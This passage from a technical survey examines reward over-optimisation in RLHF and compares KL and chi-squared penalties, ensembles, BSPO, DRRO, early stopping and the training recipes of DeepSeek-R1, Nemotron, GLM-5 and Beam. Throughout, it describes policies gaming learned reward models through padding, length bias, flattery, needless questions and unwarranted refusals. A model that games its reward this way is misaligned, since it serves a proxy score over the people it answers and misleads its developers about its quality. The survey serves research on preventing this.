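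The reference policy can also move. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, penalise distance from an anchor, a running average of the policy's past weights:

new anchor = η · old anchor + (1 − η) · current weights

If η were 0.99 and the weights moved steadily in one direction, the anchor would trail the policy by about 99 updates' worth of movement. Such a penalty limits how fast the policy moves, much as clipping does, but not how far it eventually goes. That is reasonable for Asghari's team, who retrain the reward model throughout, but risky with a frozen reward model.

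### What a distance penalty cannot do

A KL penalty penalises a departure from the reference policy by the same amount whether or not the reward model is right about it. In the three-response example from the first section, where the reward model scores a wrong answer, C, above the best one, B, the best β is about 1.1, which gives an expected gold reward of 0.38. A policy that always answered B would get 1. No value of β comes close to that, because any β that lets the policy move probability to B lets it move more to C. The penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward without correcting the reward, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acted much like stopping training early.

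*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* adds that the region near the starting policy may not match the region where the reward model is accurate. A tight penalty can therefore stop the policy from producing good responses that the reward model would have scored correctly.

The case for the penalty is practical. It needs a frozen copy of a model the developer already has, but no extra labels or training. It also works without an estimate of where the reward model is wrong, which developers usually lack. The remedies that try to do better all need such an estimate, and they fail when it is wrong.

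### Chi-squared penalties

A different measure of distance can at least stop single responses from taking over. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyse a family of penalties that includes KL. Let x be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Each penalty is the average of some function f(x) over the reference policy's responses, and the optimal policy satisfies

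f′(x) = (r − λ)/β

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. KL divergence corresponds to f(x) = x log x, which makes x an exponential function of the reward. Huang and colleagues proposed adding a chi-squared term in 2025, so that f(x) = x log x + (x − 1)². The ratio x then grows only about linearly when the reward is high.

The table compares the two. The lead is how far a response's score exceeds that of a response whose probability stays the same.

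| Lead in reward | Ratio x with KL | Ratio x with KL plus chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2β | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| 5β | 148 | 3.0 |
| 10β | 22,026 | 5.2 |

If the reward model grossly overestimates a rare response, training with KL regularisation alone can make that response common. Adding a chi-squared term limits the increase to about five times the response's original probability. The same limit applies to excellent responses, so if the starting policy gives good answers once in a thousand attempts, they will stay rare. The chi-squared term therefore suits a strong starting policy better than a weak one.

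Wu and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' work as evidence that the mixed penalty reduces over-optimisation. They also prove that, when learning uses fresh labels in every round, the total shortfall from the optimal policy over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T. The proof covers several penalties, including both in the table. But they measure the shortfall against each penalty's own optimum, so the result can't be used to rank the penalties by true quality. They also assume that the reward model can represent the true reward.

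### Penalising responses outside the data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* presents behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which replaces distance from the starting policy with a test of whether the reward model was trained on similar text. The reward model keeps its original language-model output alongside the score and learns to predict the next token in its training responses. A token counts as unsupported if this output gives it a near-zero probability. BSPO trains PPO's critic to assign the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the targets for all other tokens unchanged.

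The team tested the premise on pairs of responses, one collected during training and one from the initial model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the first response contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when it did not. The main experiments used an Alpaca-7B policy, three proxies of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The gold reward kept rising when BSPO trained the policy against each of the proxies. Most of the alternatives, which included a KL penalty and reward-model ensembles, over-optimised.

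BSPO addresses only over-optimisation that arises when the policy's outputs fall outside the reward model's training data. Where longer answers were better in that data, a policy can still exploit the resulting preference for length using tokens the data covers. The BSPO paper acknowledges that a reward model which misjudges preferences within its own data is a separate problem.

### Ensembles of reward models

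A developer can also train several reward models and distrust a score when they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), or the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation).

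If all five models give a response a score of 2, every method returns 2. If one model gives it 6 and the other four give it 1, the mean is still 2, but the worst case is 1. The variance is 4, so the third method, with a weight of 0.5, subtracts 2 from the mean and returns 0. A single faulty model can therefore raise the reward under the mean, but not under the other two methods.

The team followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Because human labellers often disagree, the team also ran a version with 25% of the gold model's labels flipped. With best-of-n at up to 12,500 samples and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than the single-model average when labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Gold reward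 did not decline in either setting under worst-case or uncertainty-weighted optimisation, but optimising the ensemble's mean reward led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious ensemble methods reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated it without notably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model trained on noisy labels, eliminating it took a penalty twenty times as large (β = 0.2), and the final gold reward was much lower.

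Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors they do not share. Coste and colleagues' five models started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same comparisons, so all five could overrate the same kind of answer.

### Uncertainty from a single model

An ensemble multiplies the cost of scoring. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses one reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each response. It takes the middle of the range as the score and calibrates the width on held-out data. GRPO then multiplies each advantage by

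signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this response)

where the noise variance comes from the width of the range, and the signal variance is what remains of the group's variance after subtracting the average noise.

The paper's example of the problem is a group of four answers to a request for a brief tip. A padded, repetitive answer scores 20 and a good one scores 8. The group's mean is 9, so GRPO gives the padded answer an advantage of 1.66 and the good answer −0.15. A wide range for the padded answer would shrink its advantage towards zero, but the good answer's advantage would still be negative because the method computes the mean from the unweighted scores.

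The experiments show that the method improves reward predictions. On the half of the test responses that the model was most certain about, it explained 79.4% of the variation in UltraFeedback ratings, against 77.0% for the best alternative. The abstract says that the method reduces reward hacking, but the paper reports no gold reward or win rate for a trained policy and leaves broader tests of online RLHF to future work. The method may not reduce reward hacking when responses are unlike any in the training data, because the predicted range reflects how much ratings vary among responses similar to the training data and isn't guaranteed to be wide for unfamiliar ones.

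### Robust regret

Wang and colleagues assume that the learned rewards for a prompt may be wrong by a total of up to δ. Under this assumption, standard robust optimisation chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Their method, distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO), instead chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, which is the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy for the same corrected rewards.

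Take three responses with learned rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and let δ = 2. The worst case for reward is an error in the response the policy chooses most often, so the standard method spreads probability evenly over the first two responses, giving each 0.5. The worst case for regret is that a response the policy rarely chooses is better than its learned reward suggests. DRRO gives the first response 0.75 and the second 0.25, so that the worst-case regret is the same whichever of the two has been underestimated.

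Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO gets at least as much true reward as the standard method whenever the reward model ranks the responses correctly. But over-optimisation is worst when the ranking is wrong, and DRRO can then do worse than the standard method. For example, if the response scored 2 has a true reward of 0 and the one scored 1 has a true reward of 1, the standard method gets 0.5 and DRRO gets 0.25.

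DRRO adds a bonus to the scores of sampled responses before GRPO standardises them, and increases δ as the policy's KL divergence grows. The team trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on HH prompts without a KL penalty, averaged the results over five runs, and reported rewards as gains over the starting policy.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
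| DRRO | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Standard robust optimisation | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

DRRO reached a higher gold reward than GRPO at a lower proxy reward, as a remedy for over-optimisation should. However, Wang and colleagues set the initial δ by comparing the proxy with a stronger reward model, and tuned other settings using a stronger model's scores on held-out prompts. A developer with such a model might train on it directly, unless running it at every step takes too much compute. The policy was also very small by 2026 standards.

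The ensembles and BSPO did worse here than plain PPO, although each had beaten PPO in its own paper. The choice of measure may partly explain this. Coste and colleagues compared policies at the end of training, when a method can look good just by preventing a decline. Wang and colleagues compared peak performance, which excessive caution can lower and which doesn't improve when a method prevents a later decline. Differences in models and tuning may explain the rest.

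### Retraining the reward model

Training the reward model on fresh comparisons reduces its uncertainty about new responses, which cautious scoring only works around. In their iterated experiments, Wolf and colleagues tried three ways to train each round's reward model: on the latest comparisons alone, on a fixed-size mixture from all rounds, or on all the comparisons collected so far.

Pooling the data from all rounds gave by far the highest gold reward. But by the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as much data as the others, which may explain much of its lead. It also takes more compute to train with every round.

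The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the SFT model was safe because it discards any bad behaviour the policy has learned, but it also discards the progress. Policies continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. A better reward model can stop rewarding bad behaviour, but the optimiser can't reinforce an alternative if the policy no longer produces one.

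Asghari and colleagues shorten the rounds to a single batch. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model answers 64 prompts, a simulated rater chooses between two answers to each, and both the reward model and the policy are updated before the next batch. The most efficient version samples sixteen answers per prompt, uses 100 small networks attached to the reward model to predict the outcome of every possible pairing, and sends the rater the pair on which their predictions vary most. The reward model learns little from comparing two answers that make the same point in different words, so this version rarely selects such pairs.

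With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The paper also projects a thousandfold reduction, with a million labels matching the results of a billion used offline. That projection extends fitted curves and assumes the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as much data as the team used. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro both provided the labels and judged the results, so the tenfold reduction has yet to be shown with people.

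Frequent retraining alone did not prevent collapse. The team reports that earlier online algorithms improve for a while and then "tank". They avoided this by adding a small positive constant to the signal for every response. If the responses came from the current policy, the constant would not change the expected gradient, by the same proof that justifies baselines. But the team sampled only from the five most likely tokens at each step, so the constant probably works by keeping probability on those tokens and away from unlikely text.

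### Stopping at the peak

The simplest remedy is to save the policy at intervals and keep the version that a separate judge prefers. This can help more than any change to the algorithm. In Ono and colleagues' experiment with Pythia 1B, it would have preserved the gain that Dr. GRPO had almost entirely lost by the end of training.

The proxy reward cannot replace a separate measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tested constrained PPO, which finds the proxy score at which quality starts to fall and then holds the policy near that score. The proxy reward stayed near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Two policies with the same proxy score can differ in quality, so a threshold found in one run is unreliable for another.

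Choosing the best of many checkpoints also selects for luck. If the judge marks each of 1,000 prompts as a win or a loss, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The best of 20 equally good checkpoints would then look about 3 points better than it is. Asghari and colleagues saved about 20 checkpoints for their offline baseline, chose between them on one set of 1,000 prompts, and measured the final win rate on another.

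The judge's errors must also differ from the reward model's, or training will stop too late. Occasional human comparisons are the best protection against this, and comparing a few checkpoints takes far fewer labels than training a new reward model. Early stopping cannot raise the peak, so a developer who can locate the peak should choose among the other remedies by how high they raise it.

### Can developers drop the KL penalty?

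Many developers who train reasoning models on verifiable rewards set the KL penalty coefficient β to zero. A program that checks a final answer is as accurate on unfamiliar text as on familiar text, so the main reason for staying near the reference policy disappears. Learning to write long chains of reasoning may also require moving far from the starting policy, which the penalty would discourage. Removing the penalty saves memory too.

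Even then, the penalty has other uses. Shah and colleagues found that it can stabilise asynchronous training on stale samples. They also list forgotten skills and degraded natural language among the problems it is meant to prevent. And a verifier that checks only part of an answer, like the one Moya and colleagues tested, can be exploited much as a reward model can.

The argument from accuracy does not apply to learned rewards, because a reward model's accuracy depends on how far the policy has moved. Gao and colleagues still left out the penalty in most of their PPO runs, and Wang and colleagues in all of theirs, but both were studying the effects of policy drift and had a gold model to show them where quality peaked. Wang and colleagues' policies, including those trained with DRRO, could still deteriorate after drifting too far. A developer with a reliable judge and frequent checkpoints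 can take the same risk. For a developer without them, Coste and colleagues' results favour keeping a small penalty even when the reward scores are already cautious.

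## Which optimisers do developers use with learned rewards?

Published recipes moved from PPO in 2022 to GRPO and its close variants in 2025 and 2026, and some in between used DPO, which needs fewer computing resources than PPO. Savings in computing resources explain the move away from PPO better than evidence on quality does. Developers still use learned rewards, but mainly for writing, conversation and safety, where no program can check the answer.

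### From PPO to GRPO

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO in 2022. According to Lambert, ChatGPT was also widely known to use a variant of PPO, and many early projects built on that. Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023 with rejection sampling, a method much like RAFT, followed by PPO. For Llama 3, in 2024, it replaced PPO with DPO.

GRPO became famous in January 2025 through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model trained mostly on verifiable rewards. NVIDIA later used GRPO for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and Z.ai used a modified version for the reasoning stage of *GLM-5* (2026). DeepSeek used GRPO again for the specialist models it merged into *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the start-up Reflection used it for the model in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). All these developers combined learned rewards with verifiable ones. In the table, "scalar" marks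 reward models that return only a number, rather than generative judges.

| Model | Learned reward | Where it applied | Stated precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | two scalar models, for helpfulness and safety | last 400 steps of the final stage | few training steps |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | generative model | RLHF | generative instead of Bradley-Terry model |
| GLM-5 | scalar and generative models | general tasks, such as writing and translation | several kinds of reward combined |
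| Nemotron 3 Super | generative model that follows written principles | main stage and a final RLHF stage | training on all tasks at once |
| DeepSeek-V4 | generative model, which is the policy itself | tasks that are hard to verify | training the judge with RL too |
| Beam | generative model that compares two answers | open-ended conversation | fresh human labels, a length penalty, graders for known exploits |

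### DeepSeek-R1's last 400 steps

DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on rule-based rewards alone. It did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them would take a lot of computation and complicate the process. DeepSeek-R1 went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, each followed by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek intended the second reinforcement learning stage to make the model more helpful and harmless as well as better at reasoning.

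That final stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added general prompts and preference-based rewards only for the last 400. In the revised report, DeepSeek explains that more steps with preference-based rewards "may lead to reward hacking".

DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, provided the preferences used to train the helpfulness reward model. It judged each pair of answers four times, with the order randomised, and the team averaged the verdicts. The team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score, and kept preferred and rejected answers similar in overall length so that the reward model would not just learn to favour long ones. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user reads. A separate safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored both the reasoning and the summary.

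*DeepSeek-R1* presents evidence of reward hacking from a run in which the helpfulness reward rises while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. This evidence is limited because Codeforces measures programming, so the run may show that training for helpfulness eroded a skill the reward never measured. That could happen even with an accurate helpfulness reward. Establishing over-optimisation in the strict sense would require people or an independent judge to find that answers to general prompts had become less helpful.

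DeepSeek had reason to limit the number of steps, because little else constrained the policy. In the first stage, the KL coefficient was 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and the final stage kept most of the same settings. Under the standard objective, a coefficient of 0.001 subtracts only 0.1 points of reward for a KL divergence of 100 nats (GRPO standardises rewards, so the exact penalty differs). DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty covered only the drift since the last replacement. Clipping added little constraint, because the first stage used ε = 10, which sets the upper limit on the probability ratio at 11 and the lower limit below zero, which no ratio can reach.

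These loose settings are much riskier with a learned reward, but they make sense for reasoning. DeepSeek's team argues that a policy may need to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. It also found that a low clipping limit removed the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance.

### Generative reward models

By 2026, several developers had replaced scalar reward models or added generative ones. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA cites studies in which generative models generalised better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduced the risk of reward hacking. In *GLM-5*, Z.ai says that scalar models give steadier scores than generative ones and make training efficient, but that policies exploit them more easily. Z.ai therefore combined both kinds with rule-based rewards. It also showed the model expert human answers, because training only on model-written text tends to produce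 wordy, formulaic prose.

DeepSeek went further and dropped scalar reward models. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy itself scores answers to hard-to-verify prompts against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says that this makes scoring very robust and needs few human labels. But a policy and a judge that share weights probably share weaknesses too. If the model gives high scores to answers because they sound confident, it may reward its own confident guesses. Raychev and colleagues' experiments with stories showed that policies can over-optimise against separate generative judges too.

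NVIDIA and DeepSeek also chose opposite schedules. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA used its generative reward model throughout the main training stage, alongside mathematics, code and other tasks, and again in a separate RLHF stage at the end. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the model family, reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than the company's earlier practice of one stage per task. This is possibly because verifiable tasks in the same batch penalise any exploit that also damages reasoning, although they would not penalise one that appears only in conversation, such as flattery.

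Developers can also combine both kinds of reward on the same prompt. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Alibaba did this for Qwen2.5-Math in 2024 by adding a reward model's score to a right-or-wrong reward.

### Beam's first attempt collapsed

Reflection gives an unusually open account of over-optimisation in Beam, a model it released. To train Beam for conversation, Reflection used a generative reward model to compare each of Beam's answers with a fixed answer from another model. The comparison covered nine qualities, including correctness, focus and tone, and produced one of five verdicts, from strongly against Beam's answer to strongly in favour. Reflection also tried scoring answers one at a time, but the scores within each group covered only about a quarter of the available range.

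With the first version of this recipe, the policy's rating on a separate set of conversation tests peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. When Reflection switched to stronger judges and stronger comparison answers, the rating levelled off early instead of collapsing. After the team fixed specific exploits, the rating rose throughout training and ended higher than in either earlier attempt.

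Some of the fixes targeted habits that the judge scored too highly. A penalty on the length of the final answer offset the judge's bias towards longer ones. Training on customer-service tasks, which require the model to ask for missing details, had taught it to ask needless questions in ordinary conversation. Reflection added one grader that lowered the reward for unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions, and another that did so for withheld content, such as an unwarranted refusal. It set the strength of each penalty according to how often the grader's flags matched human labels.

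Every two weeks, people also compared answers from the latest versions of the model on 200 to 300 prompts. These comparisons showed that thorough coverage of the question mattered most to people for the early, weaker versions, and that staying focused mattered more as the policy improved. A reward model frozen at the start would have kept rewarding coverage after it had stopped being the main problem.

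The final check used human raters, which makes it stronger than most of the research on over-optimisation. Reflection's automated judge predicted that Beam would beat GLM-5.2 in 56.5% of comparisons, and the raters preferred Beam in 56.3%. However, the check compared two finished models, so it does not show whether people would have noticed the first recipe's collapse at the same point as the automated tests detected it.

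Reflection also tries to forecast which habits training will reinforce. Suppose a habit appears in a share p of the policy's answers and scores g standard deviations higher than the alternatives. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, the log-odds of the habit then grow at a rate proportional to

g · p · (1 − p)

The value of p(1 − p) rises from about 0.05 at p = 0.05 to 0.25 at p = 0.5, so a habit that is barely noticeable at first can spread about five times as fast once half the answers have it. The team measures p and g before training, from a few dozen groups of scored answers. It used the same theory to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs, and the predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. Those gains are in the proxy reward, so the method helps against over-optimisation only if someone has already recognised the habit as a flaw.

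### KL settings in other recipes

Other recent recipes that give a KL setting usually use a loose one. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), on a family of Hebrew models, lists a coefficient of 0.01 for GRPO, which is ten times DeepSeek-R1's but still small. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses the mean reward as its baseline and keeps replacing the reference policy, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026). That paper proves that such training reaches a near-optimal policy, but the proof depends on these replacements, and "optimal" means optimal for the reward used in training. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), five runs that trained small add-on modules for NVIDIA's model used CISPO without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation.

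Most of this work focuses on reasoning and tool use, so it provides little evidence about how far a policy can drift before a learned reward becomes unreliable. DeepSeek's step limit and Reflection's regular human labels suggest that developers who loosen the penalty need another way to notice or prevent a decline.

### Merging specialists by distillation

Training for DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Beam ends with on-policy distillation. The model being trained writes answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a teacher, an earlier model trained for that kind of task. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the previous stage of mixed reinforcement learning with this method and uses more than ten teachers. Z.ai adopted the method for GLM-5 because training for one goal after another had weakened earlier skills.

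Distillation minimises KL(π ‖ π_teacher), which has the same form as the RLHF objective but with the teacher in place of π_opt. It needs no reward model because the teacher already exists.

Distillation also confines the learned reward to one teacher. Reflection trained its conversation teacher separately from its reasoning and coding teacher, and could test each before merging them. A developer can therefore stop training the conversation teacher when its performance peaks, without cutting short the training in mathematics or code. But if the conversation teacher has already learned to exploit its reward model, the final model will learn the same behaviour.

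### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's 2022 paper on its assistant both described PPO training in detail. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 confirmed that the company had used RLHF but withheld details of the training method. Even specialists have little information about how current closed models are trained. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, describe GPT-6 Astra as incorporating advances in reinforcement learning, a description that does not specify the optimiser, the source of the rewards or the KL setting.

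Most of the available information on recent practice therefore concerns developers who release their models' weights. GRPO's popularity among them is not evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use it.

### Why developers dropped the critic

DeepSeek's own comparison suggests that GRPO's main advantage over PPO was practical. The team trained a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token, on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual default of λ = 0.95, but nearly caught up when λ was raised to 1. *DeepSeek-R1* recommends GRPO because it needs less tuning, memory and computation. PPO's improvement at λ = 1 matches Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that PPO worked best when it relied least on the critic's intermediate predictions.

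Omitting the critic saves a lot of memory at DeepSeek's scale. DeepSeek-R1's base model has 671 billion parameters, so a critic of the same size would need about 1.3 terabytes for its weights alone at 16-bit precision.

DeepSeek also argues that the critic has little to learn from when a model reasons at length, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote, which makes a partial response a poor guide to the final reward. This argument applies to learned rewards when a model reasons at length before answering an ordinary question, but it is much weaker for the short answers of earlier chatbots.

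Verifiable rewards helped GRPO spread, but they were not the original reason for using it, since DeepSeek first used it with a reward model. They mostly changed which tasks developers train on. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that finishes its training with a variant of GRPO. The developers explain that a program could check the answer to every prompt, so they avoided training a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". That reason for choosing verifiable rewards would apply equally to PPO.

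Once a company has built a system that runs GRPO on mathematics and code, sending conversation prompts through it is easier than maintaining a second optimiser. NVIDIA's practice of training on all tasks together practically requires a single optimiser. GRPO probably became common with learned rewards for these reasons, since none of the developers above say they chose it because it over-optimises less than PPO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may even increase over-optimisation.

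Efficiency can also be a reason to use a critic. Z.ai used groups of 32 responses for reasoning in GLM-5, but turned to SAO for GLM-5.2. SAO's critic takes up memory, but it avoids the delay of waiting for a whole group on long agent tasks.
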